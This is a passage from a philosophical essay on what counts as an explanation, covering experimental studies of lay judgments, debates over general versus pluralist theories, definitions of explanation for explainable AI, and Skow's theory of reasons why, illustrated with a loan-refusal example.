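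People also look for explanations when they are alone. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) answers that they are trying to become able to explain something to a listener, even if they have no listener in mind. The account therefore requires only that communication be possible, which brings it closer to Craver's view than its title suggests.

### Accounts that nobody can follow

Arguments about hyper-complex explanations rely on the judgment that such things are explanations. Philosophers tend to share it. At a 2011 meeting of about forty philosophers interested in mechanisms, someone asked whether a computer simulation that defied understanding would have to produce understanding to be an explanation, and only one person raised a hand to say yes. A group of psychologists and philosophers at the University of Illinois investigated whether other people agree with the majority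 at that meeting.

In the group's first study, Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues, in *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, recruited 297 people online. Each read three stories about a scientist who posts an account of the origin of life, of colour experiences or of gamma-ray bursts. They rated how far they agreed that the account "constitutes an explanation", from −3 to +3. After the researchers removed repeat participants and people who had misread the stories, 683 responses remained. These are the average ratings, divided by how many college science courses the participants had taken:

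| What the story said about the account | Fewer than five courses | Five or more courses |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable and accurate | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Understandable and possibly accurate | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| Understandable but later shown to be false | −0.14 | 0.09 |
| Understandable only with a better memory | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Understandable only to beings who can think in extra dimensions | −0.24 | −0.36 |
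| A text too complex for anyone | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| A simulation too complex for anyone | −0.61 | −0.37 |
| A text too exotic for anyone | −0.86 | −1.10 |

People with less science training gave clearly lower ratings to all three accounts that nobody could understand. Among people with more training, only the drop for the exotic text met the study's strict statistical threshold. The result is therefore least certain for the complex text and the simulation, which matter most here because they are closest to a billion-step trace. Each of these groups supplied only 22 to 30 ratings, too few to show that there was no difference. For the same reason, we can't conclude much from the finding that better-trained people did not rate false accounts significantly lower than accurate ones.

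Braverman and colleagues expected people to require only that an explanation be able to produce understanding. They compared explanations to solvents, since a liquid that can dissolve salt is a solvent of salt even if nobody ever puts salt in it. A later study by the same group, *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications* (Waskan, Harmon and colleagues, 2014), found that people required more. Participants read about a scientist whose computer model of gamma-ray bursts had produced understanding, could produce it but had not yet done so, or was too complex ever to produce it. They agreed more strongly that the model was an explanation when it had produced understanding than in either of the other two versions.

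In further experiments, participants read a story that did not use the word "explanation" and judged which of several claims were likely to be true. One claim was that the scientist's paper and model provided an explanation of the bursts. Both laypeople and scientists endorsed this claim more often when someone in the story had achieved understanding.

Taken literally, this would mean that a paper becomes an explanation when its first reader understands it, although neither the paper nor the stars have changed. But the result can be read in other ways. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of people who read about the model with unused potential said it was too complex for other scientists to understand, so some of them may have doubted that it had this potential. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo also point out that in one version the scientist succeeds by detecting large-scale patterns in the simulation,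 while in another nobody has yet found them. Participants might have thought that the patterns were the explanation and that the model had not supplied it until someone found them.

### The side-effect effect

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo used simpler explanations and a less direct method, which relies on a finding Joshua Knobe published in 2003. In his scenario, a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and starts the programme, which harms it. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme helps the environment instead, and the chairman is just as indifferent, most people say that he did not help it intentionally.

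This is the *side-effect effect*, in which people's judgments about someone's state of mind depend on whether a foreseen side effect is good or bad. Later experiments found the same pattern in judgments about whether the chairman knew or believed the effect would occur. They also found it when the side effect violated a norm but wasn't immoral. One proposed reason is that breaking a norm reveals more about a person than following one. For example, a chairman who pollutes for profit reveals much more about his values than one who happens to reduce pollution.

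Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo reasoned that if judgments about whether someone gave an explanation show the same effect, those judgments probably depend on states of mind too. In their main story, the programme raises carbon emissions by 25 per cent. The industry's standard allows increases of less than 5 per cent in one version and less than 45 per cent in the other, so the same programme breaks the standard in the first version and meets it in the second. Another story is about a convention on a product's colour.

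In their first experiment, with 209 people, participants attributed more knowledge and understanding to the chairman when the programme broke the norm. In the second, with 292 people, the vice-president also briefly described how the programme would cause its side effect. On a seven-point scale, agreement that he had offered an explanation averaged 5.80 when the programme broke the norm and 5.46 when it did not. Ratings of the chairman's understanding averaged 5.30 and 4.66. Participants also judged how likely it was that an unreliable recorder had captured the description. Those ratings did not differ significantly, so the norm violation had not raised every rating.

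The third experiment, with 382 people, stated outright whether each man understood why the programme would harm the environment. The norm then made almost no difference to whether people thought the vice-president had offered an explanation, with averages of 4.40 and 4.33. Understanding made a large difference:

| | Chairman understands | Chairman does not understand |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president understands | 5.70 | 4.78 |
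| Vice-president does not understand | 3.93 | 3.08 |

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo conclude that breaking the norm affected judgments about explanation only through understanding. The disappearance of the effect is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the original difference was only 0.34 points and the spread of ratings in the third experiment is compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. The table is better evidence because it does not depend on any theory of the side-effect effect. The vice-president says the same thing to the chairman in all four cases, and people are much more willing to call it an explanation when both men understand.

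The speaker's understanding mattered more than the listener's, which we would not expect from Achinstein's theory. This finding fits better with the view, which Gaszczyk attributes to John Turri, that speakers should explain only what they understand. Gaszczyk's counterexample is Stella, a creationist who believes evolution is false but teaches it accurately because she thinks a teacher should present the best science. Her students come to understand evolution, so it would be strange to say that they never received a proper explanation. If people hold software to the standard they applied to the vice-president, they may be reluctant to say that a program has explained anything, however clear its output is.

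### From how people use the word to what an explanation is

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo argue that philosophers clarifying a concept have to respect how people use the word, or they may clarify a different concept. Craver replies that a theory meant to assess whether people's judgments about explanations are right cannot treat those judgments as data. But Craver also appeals to usage when he says it is natural to speak of explanations that nobody will ever discover. Fensholt argues in *Against the Linguistic Strategy for the Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* that this appeal fails to support Craver's view. If ordinary speech counts as evidence, then so should the experiments, which go against his view.

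Even so, a factor can affect people's judgments without being part of what an explanation is. Invented names and made-up mechanisms also raise people's ratings of explanations, but that doesn't mean a definition should require them. Understanding might affect judgments because it is good evidence that an explanation was given. If the chairman understood the harm after hearing the vice-president, then the vice-president probably told him why it would happen.

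Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo considered this possibility and tested the direction of influence in their second experiment. They found a statistically significant indirect effect of the norm on explanation ratings through understanding (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.37), but no significant effect in the opposite direction (−0.01 to 0.27). Because the two intervals overlap so much, they provide little evidence for one direction over the other.

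Participants in the third experiment judged whether the vice-president had "offered the chairman an explanation". In a follow-up with 1,253 people, some instead judged whether his words "amounted to an explanation", and the side-effect effect appeared with both wordings. Both questions are about what the vice-president said, not about whether the environmental harm would have had an explanation if he had kept quiet, so Craver could accept all of these results.

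### Different senses of one word

This suggests that the two sides are partly talking about different things. When the police officer tells the owner why the car overturned, that act is an explanation in what philosophers call the *communicative* sense. The blow-out is an explanation in the *ontic* sense, and the written report is one in the *representational* sense. Hempel had already distinguished explaining something to a particular person from explanation in a sense that does not depend on persons. According to *Peter Achinstein and the Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, Achinstein's theory does not undermine this distinction.

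Separating the senses removes much of the dispute, but people can still disagree about whether a model that nobody can follow is an explanation in the representational sense, which is what the Illinois group asked. Potochnik argues that the audience affects even the ontic sense. For example, vampire bats that have fed regurgitate blood for roost-mates that have not, and biologists may have different interests when they ask why the bats share food rather than keep it. Some want to know how natural selection favoured sharing, and the answer may be that unsuccessful bats risk starvation and bats that share receive blood in return. Others want to know how the habit passes from one generation to the next, and the answer may involve genes or learning.

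Both answers address the same behaviour and the same contrast. David Lewis would have said that they are parts of one complete explanation, the bats' whole causal history. Potochnik thinks that combining them would make a worse explanation for either group, because it would suggest that the advantage of sharing depends on how bats inherit the habit. Bokulich (2016), in *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation*, also makes explanation relative to a research project, since in her view what we explain directly is a representation of a phenomenon.

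The bat example shows that an audience's interests help determine which facts answer its question. But choosing a question is different from understanding the answer. A biologist can ask how sharing spreads through the population, and the correct answer can involve so many genes that no one ever understands it.

### Whether understanding belongs in the definition

An applicant who cannot read formulas learns nothing from the letter with the lender's formula and arithmetic, but an engineer who reads it sees at once why the lender refused her. If an explanation must be understood to count as one, the same true statement is an explanation when the engineer reads it but not when the applicant does. We can avoid this contradiction by calling it an explanation *for* the engineer, but we still need a term for what he understood and she did not.

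Defining explanation by understanding also risks circularity. Understanding here means grasping why or how something is so. If an explanation is whatever produces that grasp, we have defined it in terms of the reasons why the outcome came about. Without those reasons, the definition could not exclude the misleading letter, because it would have to accept any letter that makes the applicant feel she understands.

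Requiring only a capacity to produce understanding, as with the solvent, seems a reasonable compromise, but it is hard to say whose understanding counts. If only people as they are now count, Craver's objection about complicated diseases applies again. If any possible mind counts, the billion-step trace qualifies as an explanation, because a being with an enormous memory could follow it.

Leaving understanding out also creates a problem, because the trace might then count as an explanation. Much of it would still fail, though, because many of those multiplications could probably each be changed slightly without reversing the refusal. Listing them all is like listing the path of every molecule in a gas. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, meaning a shorter description from which someone could reproduce the data or predict new cases. A trace that merely repeats the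 computation is not compressed in this sense.

Removing the irrelevant steps might still leave a million that matter. Under a definition that doesn't require understanding, this shorter list is an explanation even though no human could use it. That is a smaller problem than those created by requiring understanding, because we can accept the list as an explanation and add that it doesn't explain the refusal to anyone. Understanding therefore belongs in the definition of explaining something *to someone*, not in the definition of an explanation. A lender that sends the applicant its formula has given her an explanation but has not explained the refusal to her, and she can reasonably complain about that even if she disputes none of the figures.

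## Can one definition cover every field?

Hempel meant his model to fit every subject, whether the question was why an event occurred, why a law holds or why an act is right. Most later philosophers were less ambitious. Supporters of causal accounts, for instance, usually accept that mathematics needs a different account, because numbers don't cause anything. If explanations in different fields share nothing but the name, any general definition will be either wrong about some of them or too vague to be useful.

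### Nickel's argument for a general theory

In *How General Do Theories of Explanation Have to Be?* (2010), Nickel argues against two ways of giving up on a general theory. *Moderates* think that science, mathematics and ethics each have their own kind of explanation, and that these kinds have nothing substantive in common. *Sceptics*, among whom Nickel counts van Fraassen, think that any truth can explain any other in some context. Scientists often accept a hypothesis because it would best explain the data. Scepticism would undermine this reasoning, because if every hypothesis explains the data in some context, the fact that one does so is no reason to prefer it.

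Nickel looks at how people use sentences of the form "*p* because *q*", such as these two about the moon:

- The moon appears there because it was at location *l* earlier.
- The moon appears there because it will be at location *l′* later.

People accept the sentence about the earlier location and reject the one about the later location, although the moon really was at *l* and will be at *l′*. Nickel negates the rejected sentence to check whether it is false or just an odd thing to say. It sounds fine to deny that the moon appears where it does because of its later location, so the denial is presumably true and the original sentence false. "Because" therefore requires more than the truth of both *p* and *q*.

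Moderates and sceptics need to account for this extra requirement without admitting that it holds everywhere. Nickel thinks their best option is to say that "*p* because *q*" is true in a context if and only if:

1. *p* is true.
2. *q* is true.
3. *q* addresses the contrast that the context supplies.
4. *q* stands in the relevance relation that the context supplies.

The relevance relation could then be causation in astronomy and something else in mathematics. Nickel argues in two steps that it does not vary from field to field.

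He begins with an electrical conductor on a space probe, which warps when a strong current passes through it in the Earth's magnetic field. Both the current and the field were necessary for the warping, and someone who already knows about one wants to hear about the other. A single sentence can truthfully give both answers, by saying that the conductor warped because of the current and because of the field. This counts against the claim, which a sceptic might make, that each answer is true only in its own context.

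The sceptic could reply that the context changes halfway through that sentence to make the second half true. Philosophers of language call this accommodation, and listeners can normally refuse the change. If I say that Adam ate the apple because Eve offered it to him, you can object that he might have juggled it instead. But nobody can sensibly object that the conductor warped only because of the current. Nickel concludes that both answers were true all along, and that fixing the contrast also fixes the relevance relation.

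Nickel then looks for answers from different domains that address the same contrast. Sue knocked on a door, rather than not knocking, because she wanted to go inside, and also because it would have been rude not to knock. A calculator showed 4 after someone entered 2 + 2 because of its wiring, and also because 2 + 2 = 4. If the contrast determines the relevance relation, the wiring and the sum must explain the 4 in the same way. A sum causes nothing, so they can't both explain it causally, and Nickel concludes that causal accounts fail even within science.

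Nickel admits that this does not refute every form of moderation and presents it as a way to test particular versions. He also leaves open what makes one explanation better than another and what answers to why-questions and how-questions have in common.

### The reply from Díez, Khalifa and Leuridan

In *General Theories of Explanation*, Díez, Khalifa and Leuridan (2013) respond that Nickel has given no good reason to believe that any substantive constraint holds in every domain. They call a constraint substantive if it can make "*p* because *q*" false even when *p* and *q* are true. For example, John Hinckley Jr. shot Ronald Reagan, and Reagan died, but not because Hinckley shot him. A causal requirement would rule out this explanation, but it would not apply in mathematics. Nickel never states a requirement that would apply everywhere, and argues only by eliminating the alternatives.

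Their main objection is that the conductor argument is circular. Nickel observes that an answer is true in two contexts and infers that "because" expresses the same relation in both. A sceptic can say that it expresses one relation when we ask about the current, another when we ask about the field, and a third in the combined sentence, and that all three sentences happen to be true. Nickel can rule this out only by assuming that the contrast fixes the relevance relation, which is what he set out to prove.

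They also reject the examples from different domains. If Sue neither knew nor cared that it was rude not to knock, that was not why she knocked. If we add that she knew and cared, the explanation becomes psychological, like the explanation that she wanted to go inside. Similarly, a faulty calculator might show 4 by luck, and if we add that the wiring correctly carries out addition, the explanation belongs to engineering. Even if the examples worked, psychology and ethics could share a relevance relation that does not apply in physics.

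This last point shows that Nickel has not proved his conclusion. The charge of circularity is less damaging, because it shows only that a sceptic can consistently assume three relations and gives no reason to assume more than one. Díez and colleagues say that sceptics need not explain why contexts shift, since they may not expect there to be an explanation. This reply keeps scepticism consistent but does not make it more plausible.

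Their treatment of Sue and the calculator may even support Nickel's view. A rule of politeness explains Sue's knock only if the rule influenced her, and a sum explains the calculator's display only if the machine's design makes the display depend on sums. Both domains seem to require that something connect the fact to the outcome.

Díez and colleagues also doubt that explanation always runs in one direction. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure *P*, volume *V*, number of particles *N* and temperature *T*, with *k* a constant:

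*PV* = *NkT*

They say that for a given container of gas in equilibrium, we can explain the temperature by the pressure and volume, or the pressure by the temperature and volume. Shaheen (2017), in *Explanatory Pluralism and Philosophy of Language*, replies that nobody can properly assert both at once, except in the sense "because" has in "He likes her, because he brought her moss". The moss is our evidence that he likes her, not what makes him like her. Similarly, we can infer the temperature from a pressure reading without explaining it.

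Two physical examples support Shaheen. If we heat a sealed, rigid tank, the rise in temperature explains the rise in pressure, not the reverse. If we push a piston into an insulated cylinder, temperature and pressure both rise, and the push explains both. In each case, the explanation has a direction that the equation does not specify.

Díez and colleagues argue similarly about the moon. When we compare Newton's theory with Kepler's laws, which merely describe orbits, it sounds acceptable to deny that the moon appears there because it was at *l* earlier. By Nickel's test, the sentence he accepts would then be false too. Shaheen replies that they have changed the context, since people would not accept that sentence while making such a comparison.

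If Shaheen is right, at least one substantive constraint on explanation does not depend on the subject matter. This constraint is weak, because other relations, such as "taller than", also run in only one direction. Díez and colleagues do not claim to have shown that a general theory is impossible.

### The case for several kinds of explanation

Explanatory pluralists think that explanations come in several kinds that no single account can cover. The philosopher Marc Lange, discussed in *The Prospects for a Monist Theory of Non-causal Explanation*, does not try to show that even the non-causal explanations within science all work the same way. Hall (2026), in *A pluralistic account of scientific explanation and reduction*, argues against starting from one theory and applying it to every discipline. Târziu, however, worries in *Some Concerns Regarding Explanatory Pluralism* that pluralism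 lets theories of explanation multiply unchecked.

Monists think that one relation makes all explanations explanatory. According to *Non-causal Explanations in the Humanities*, some of them say this relation is counterfactual dependence, meaning that the thing explained would have been different if the thing explaining it had been different. This extends Woodward's idea beyond causes. But the paper's examples from the humanities seem to favour pluralism.

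The philosopher Matteo Colombo argues that psychological research points to several concepts of explanation in everyday reasoning. His own experiments show how much people's judgments vary. In *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power*, Colombo, Bucher and Sprenger (2017) asked people to read short reports of fictitious studies and rate how strongly they agreed that a hypothesis explained the results. Some hypotheses were credible, such as a link between anabolic steroids and physical strength, and others were not, such as a link between eating pizza and immunity to flu.

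Across five experiments, credibility strongly affected the ratings and influenced which other factors mattered. When a hypothesis was credible, the study's sample size and the strength of the statistical association affected its rating, but changing "is associated with" to "leads to" did not.

These results do not show that people have several concepts of explanation. People judge a house by its price, size and location without having three concepts of a house. Stronger evidence would be people saying that something is an explanation in one sense but not in another. The earlier finding that mechanisms affect ratings of explanations more than ratings of causes doesn't provide such evidence, because it distinguishes explanation from causation, not one kind of explanation from another.

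Shaheen similarly argues that a vague word can have many possible sharper definitions without being ambiguous. We could define "tall" as over 180 centimetres or over 190, but the word does not have a separate meaning for each. So the existence of many definitions of explanation is not in itself evidence for pluralism. Showing that "because" means one thing in sociology and another in physics would be evidence, but Shaheen finds no sign of this in how people speak. His own monism is qualified, since he thinks "because" has two senses, one causal and one that extends the causal sense by metaphor to cases where one fact holds in virtue of another.

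For AI, Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four types of explanation, according to whether they concern the system or its social setting, and a particular case or a general pattern. The loan example can illustrate all four:

| | Particular case | General pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The system | *Diagnostic*: the applicant's income and missed payments gave her a score of 2 | *Expectation*: each further missed payment lowers anyone's score by 3 |
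| The social setting | *Explication*: a letter about the refusal that this applicant can follow | *Role*: why the bank uses a formula for this decision, and who can overrule it |

In Yao's view, none of the four types can replace the others. After a plane crash, the flight recorder may reveal what went wrong in the aircraft, but investigators also examine the pilots, the maintenance crews and the regulations. Similarly, calling a list of important inputs "the explanation" of an AI decision could give that list too much authority. Yao also notes that the types depend on one another, because an account that people can follow still has to match what the model did.

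But Yao also says that people ask for explanations for one reason, to identify where they could intervene to get a desired effect. A monist could therefore accept the whole table. The diagnostic and expectation types explain different things, while an explication may contain the same facts as a diagnosis in words that suit the reader. A role explanation can include a justification, because the bank may have to defend its use of the formula as well as say how it came to use it.

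### From a theory to a working definition

A theory of what all explanations have in common is true or false, and one clear counterexample can refute it. People adopt a working definition for a purpose and can judge it by how well it serves that purpose. It can depart from ordinary usage where that usage is unclear. Some philosophers think explanation is a cluster concept, meaning that any of several sets of features is enough to make something an explanation, but no feature is common to all explanations. Even if they are right, a working definition could still pick out the cases that matter for a given purpose.

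In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method for replacing a vague concept with a sharper one, which he called *explication*. This has nothing to do with Yao's use of the word. Carnap set four requirements, which Shaheen quotes:

1. *Similarity*: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, although considerable differences are allowed.
2. *Exactness*: explicit rules govern its use and connect it to other scientific concepts.
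3. *Fruitfulness*: it helps people formulate many general statements, such as scientific laws.
4. *Simplicity*: it is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

One of Carnap's examples was "fish". People once used the word for almost any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales, and they can state many more generalisations about the animals that remain. The new concept is more useful, though the old usage was not exactly mistaken.

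Hempel meant his model to replace a vague notion of explanation with a precise one, not to describe how scientists talk. Erik Weber and other pluralists associated with Ghent University object that he should have surveyed scientists or studied their writings. Shaheen replies that Hempel made no claims about scientists' opinions, and that people may understand something without knowing what form an explanation takes.

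Surveys can still help with part of the task. Shepherd and Justus (2015), in *X-Phi and Carnapian Explication*, hold that experiments can identify what a concept contains, which complements Carnap's method for evaluating and improving it. People are more willing to call something an explanation when someone understands it. That finding is therefore relevant to judging a definition's similarity to the ordinary concept, but it does not decide what the definition should be.

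Weber and colleagues also suggest that a philosophical definition is fruitful if it gives scientists clear guidelines. Shaheen points out that this is not what Carnap meant by "fruitful". But the standard seems reasonable for explainable AI, because engineers need to decide which outputs to call explanations and how to test them.

### Carnap's tests applied to a definition for AI

Verma, Lingenfelder and Klakow (2020) propose what they call a generic definition in *Defining Explanation in an AI Context*. Under it, an explanation represents "fair and accurate assessments" that an explainer makes to pass on relevant knowledge about a scenario to a recipient. For AI, the scenario consists of the input, the model and the output. The assessments are observations about the model or the factors that mattered to the output, and "fair and accurate" means unbiased and faithful to the model. The representation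 can be text, an image or a dialogue, and the recipient must find it acceptable. The explainer can be a person or a machine.

One of their examples is a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant already has large debts. A novice learns that the applicant already owes so much that she is unlikely to repay more. An expert is told more briefly that several earlier loans imply high risk. Both versions give the same reason, so the example fits their definition well.

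On *similarity*, the definition covers many ordinary cases, including the police officer's report on the overturned car. It excludes undiscovered causes, which Craver would call explanations, and leaves it unclear whether someone can explain something to herself. A bigger problem is that it admits accurate information that explains nothing. Suppose the bank tells the applicant how many people it refused last year and what her file says about her address. This may all be true and give her knowledge about the scenario, but it doesn't explain why the bank refused her. The word "relevant" could exclude such information, but only if we already know what makes information relevant to a why-question.

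*Exactness* is also a problem. Verma and colleagues describe the transfer of knowledge as a function of the information that the recipient gains, but give no formula or threshold. They also leave unclear whether the explainer must succeed in transferring knowledge or only try to. If the explainer must succeed, whether the lender's formula counts as an explanation again depends on who reads it. They acknowledge that the definition is difficult to apply and that nobody has a good way to model what a recipient knows. They also assume that only a model's inputs and outputs are visible, yet say that assessments in AI tend to concern its internal workings.

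The definition does better on *fruitfulness*. Verma and colleagues use it to design a system that selects the content of an explanation, structures it, chooses the wording and generates the text. The system would produce several explanations and learn from the recipient's choices. Engineers could build this system and test whether its explanations are accurate. However, a system that learns partly from what people accept may learn to produce persuasive explanations. This is risky because a plausible story or an invented name easily improves people's ratings. The designers want every explanation to be based on factual data, but a true fact about the applicant's address can still suggest a false reason.

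As for *simplicity*, "fair" adds little once "accurate" means faithful to the model. The explainer, the recipient and the form of presentation matter when someone designs a letter or a piece of software, but they would fit better in a definition of explaining something to someone. Removing these terms leaves accurate and relevant information about a scenario, and the definition would still need a criterion for relevance.

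### What a general working definition has to do

Díez and colleagues ask what anyone would gain from a constraint that holds in every domain, and doubt that it would help a scientist find causes or a mathematician prove theorems. It probably wouldn't. A shared definition has a different use, which is to let a philosopher, a psychologist and an engineer tell whether they disagree about a case or only about a word. To do this, it has to give the right answer in clear cases from all three fields:

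| Field | Should count as an explanation | Should not count |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of science | The flagpole's height, for the length of its shadow | The shadow's length, for the height of the flagpole |
| Psychology | Elizabeth's wish for fresh air, for her opening the window | A wind that never blew, for the rower's reaching the shore |
| Explainable AI | The applicant's income and missed payments, for the refusal | Her years at the address, for the refusal |

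A definition can easily include the cases in the middle column. "Information about an outcome" covers them all, but it also covers her years at the address. "Whatever answers a why-question" seems to exclude the failures, but only because we already know which answers are right. The definition has to state what connects an explanans to its outcome. If it defines an explanation as a reason for an outcome, it also has to state what makes something a reason.

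Psychologists also need to talk about false explanations, since many that people give are wrong. They can call these "proposed explanations", just as a historian of medicine can write about proposed cures that never cured anyone. Psychologists can then study why someone cited a wind that never blew, even if the definition does not count that wind as an explanation.

A definition with this purpose can openly exclude some cases. If it covers only outcomes, it excludes explanations of what a word means or how to bake a pie. It also excludes explanations of why a theorem is true, because a theorem's truth is not an outcome, although the calculator's display is. These exclusions make the definition less similar to ordinary usage, which Carnap's method allows, and the three fields lose little by them.

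The definition should also leave quality, audience and method to be specified separately. An explanation can be shallow, complicated or incomplete and still be an explanation. The audience determines which facts to mention and how to express them, since a clerk and an applicant may need different accounts of the same refusal. The method is how someone finds or computes the explanation. If the definition required Shapley values, for example, it would exclude the lender's own arithmetic, even though that arithmetic contains the actual reasons for the refusal.

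## What does it take to be a reason for an outcome?

Suppose that an explanation is a reason for an outcome. Spelled out, this means that R explains an outcome O if and only if:

1. O came about.
2. R is the case.
3. O came about because of R.

A loan applicant's two missed payments explain the lender's refusal because three conditions hold: the lender refused her, she had missed the payments, and the lender refused her because she had missed them. The third condition includes the other two, since nothing happens because of something that isn't true. Listing them separately is still useful because a proposed explanation can fail any of them.

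Several philosophers hold similar views but state them differently. Finlay (2012), in *Explaining Reasons*, goes in the opposite direction and defines a reason as an explanation why. Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, presents his theory of reasons why as a theory of answers to why-questions. He holds that explaining is, strictly speaking, something people do with words.

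### Three senses of "reason"

"A reason for the refusal" could mean a reason why the lender refused, the lender's own reason for refusing, or a justification for refusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes these using the example of Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona after Iago tricks him into thinking she has been unfaithful. Othello's own reason is that she has been unfaithful, which is false, and nothing justifies the killing. The reason why he kills her is that he *believes* she has been unfaithful, and he does believe it.

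Under the definition, a reason for an outcome must be a reason why it happened. An agent's reason can be false, and a justification can be true without having had any effect. For example, a chancellor might introduce a sugar tax only to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax may reduce child obesity, which justifies it, but that isn't why she introduced it.

The definition also covers a man who takes an umbrella on a day that stays dry. He took it because he believed it would rain, and the fact that he believed this explains his action even though no rain fell to explain it. Philosophers disagree about whether something false can be an agent's reason. Peter Unger thought it inconsistent to say both that someone's reason was that the store was going to close and that the store wasn't going to close. The definition doesn't depend on who is right, because either way it is a fact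 that the man believed it would rain.

An agent's reason for acting may be true and still not explain the action by itself. In the encyclopedia entry *Causal explanation*, Skow imagines a student, Jones, who bets her friends that there are infinitely many prime numbers. After the class on primes, she celebrates, and her reason for celebrating is that there are infinitely many. A fact about numbers can't cause her to celebrate, but her belief in it can. By contrast, when Elizabeth opens a window because the room is stuffy, the stuffiness does affect her, so both the stuffiness and her noticing it are reasons why she opens the window.

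Finlay thinks "reason" has a single meaning. When we say that plaque is a reason to brush your teeth, he thinks we mean that plaque explains why brushing would be good for some purpose, such as staying healthy. On this view, a justification is also a reason why, but it explains why an act would be good rather than why it happened. The fact that people who miss payments are bad risks explains why refusing them would be good for the bank's profits, but it may not explain why the bank refused anyone. The definition therefore works whether the word has one sense or three, provided the outcome is the refusal itself and not the merits of refusing.

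The word "for" can also mislead. McHugh (2024) points out in *On the Nature of Reasons* that rising fossil fuel emissions may be a reason why there are more forest fires, but they don't count in favour of more fires. In the definition, a reason for an outcome is always a reason why it came about.

### Causes and grounds

In the simplest version of Skow's theory, the reasons why an event happened are its causes. If a bridge collapsed because the wind reached a certain strength, the wind was a cause of the collapse. His full theory adds grounds, which make another fact hold without causing it. Pincock (2017), reviewing Skow's 2016 book *Reasons Why*, gives the example of a room that gets warmer because the average kinetic energy of its air molecules rises. The warming consists in the rise in energy, so the rise doesn't cause it.

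The loan case involves both causation and grounding. The missed payments caused the lender to refuse the applicant. If someone asks why it is true that the lender refused at least one person on Monday, the answer is that it refused this applicant. That refusal grounds the fact but does not cause it.

Väyrynen (2019), in *Reasons Why in Normative Explanation*, sets out the theory as two claims:

- Every reason why an event occurred is either a cause or a ground of it, and it is a reason because it is a cause or a ground.
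- A complete answer to a why-question lists all the reasons why, and nothing else.

Laws of nature seem to be a counterexample. If I drop a rock from one metre, it hits the ground at about 4.4 metres per second. The law that connects the impact speed *s* with the height *d* and the acceleration due to gravity *g* gives

s = √(2dg) = √(2 × 1 × 9.8) ≈ 4.4

The law seems to be part of why the rock landed at that speed, but laws don't cause rocks to land. Skow replies by distinguishing two levels of reasons. A *first-level reason* is a reason why the event happened, such as my dropping the rock from one metre. A *second-level reason* is a reason why the first-level reason is a reason. The law is second-level, because it is a reason why dropping the rock from one metre led to that speed.

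A fact can be both a reason why an outcome happened and a reason why something else was a reason for it. If I strike a match and it lights, the oxygen in the room is a reason why it lit and also a reason why striking it worked. But some facts are only the second kind of reason. Suppose Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches it. The window stayed intact because Joan stuck out her mitt, and that was a reason only because Jill had thrown the rock. Jill's throw is not itself a reason why the window stayed intact.

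In the loan case, the missed payments are a first-level reason for the refusal. The scoring rule is a second-level reason, because it is why missed payments count against an applicant. But the lender chose this rule, and the applicant would have got her loan under a more lenient one, so the choice is also a cause of the refusal. In this respect the rule is more like the oxygen than the law about falling rocks, since nobody chose the law.

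Skow uses the two levels to argue that Hempel mistook laws for reasons why events happen, when they are reasons why causes have the effects they do. The mistake is easy to make because people often mention laws when they answer why-questions. Skow explains this by saying that a good response can contain more than an answer. If Sally asks whether Caleb is coming to the party, the answer is "no", but "He's sick" is a good response because it also tells her why. Someone who mentions the law when asked about the rock likewise answers the next question, why the cause had that effect, before anyone asks it.

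### Disputes about the theory

Lawler (2019), in *Levels of Reasons Why and Answers to Why Questions*, accepts the two levels for the sake of argument but denies that answers can contain only first-level reasons. A statement can be part of an answer without being an answer by itself, as "I swam five metres" can be when someone asks how you rescued a swimmer. The law could likewise be part of the answer about the rock.

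Lawler also argues that such answers are sometimes incomplete without a second-level reason. In one example, which she takes from Marc Lange, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children. For Skow, the reasons are that she had 23 strawberries and that she had three children. But her failure also seems to depend on the fact that 3 does not divide 23. If a why-question asks what an event depended on, Lawler thinks a complete answer should include this fact.

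*Preliminaries* (2023), the opening chapter of a book on explanation, defends Skow. If you ask who made a sound and someone gives you a name, the answer will satisfy you only if you know that the name belongs to something that can make sounds, but that knowledge needn't be part of the answer. The chapter also argues that if whatever links a reason to its outcome is itself a reason for the outcome, then something must link that reason to the outcome too, and so on in an infinite regress. Pincock is more sympathetic to laws and other regularities. He argues that, on Woodward's view, causation consists partly in a regularity connecting cause and effect, so it is reasonable to count the regularity as part of the reason.

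The definition doesn't need to settle this dispute. Everyone involved can agree that the missed payments are a reason for the refusal and that the rule connects the two. The definition can therefore allow an explanation to include a reason together with whatever links it to the outcome. The link isn't enough by itself, because "each missed payment takes off three points" doesn't explain why someone was refused unless they missed payments.

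Väyrynen's objection concerns moral explanations. If I promised to rake the leaves, then I ought to rake them, but only if I am able to. The promise makes raking my duty, and my ability is an *enabler*, a condition that allows the promise to do so. Väyrynen argues that an enabler can belong in a complete answer about why the promise counts without being a reason on either level. On Skow's theory, it would be a reason only if it were a cause or a ground, but those relations run in one direction, while enabling can run both ways. In an example from Shlomit Cohen, the footballer Bale's being a good forward enables Ronaldo to be one, and vice versa.

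The fact that I ought to rake the leaves is not an outcome in the definition's sense, but outcomes have enablers too. Väyrynen says that a match's dryness enables it to light when struck but isn't a reason why it lit. Skow counts the oxygen as a reason, although it seems to play the same part as the dryness. In the loan case, the lender's computer had to be working. If we ask only what would have changed the outcome, we can't separate such background conditions from the other reasons. It seems simplest to count them all as reasons and let the contrast determine which are worth mentioning. The working computer doesn't explain why the lender refused this applicant rather than approving her, since the lender used the same computer to approve other people that day.

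### What "because" requires

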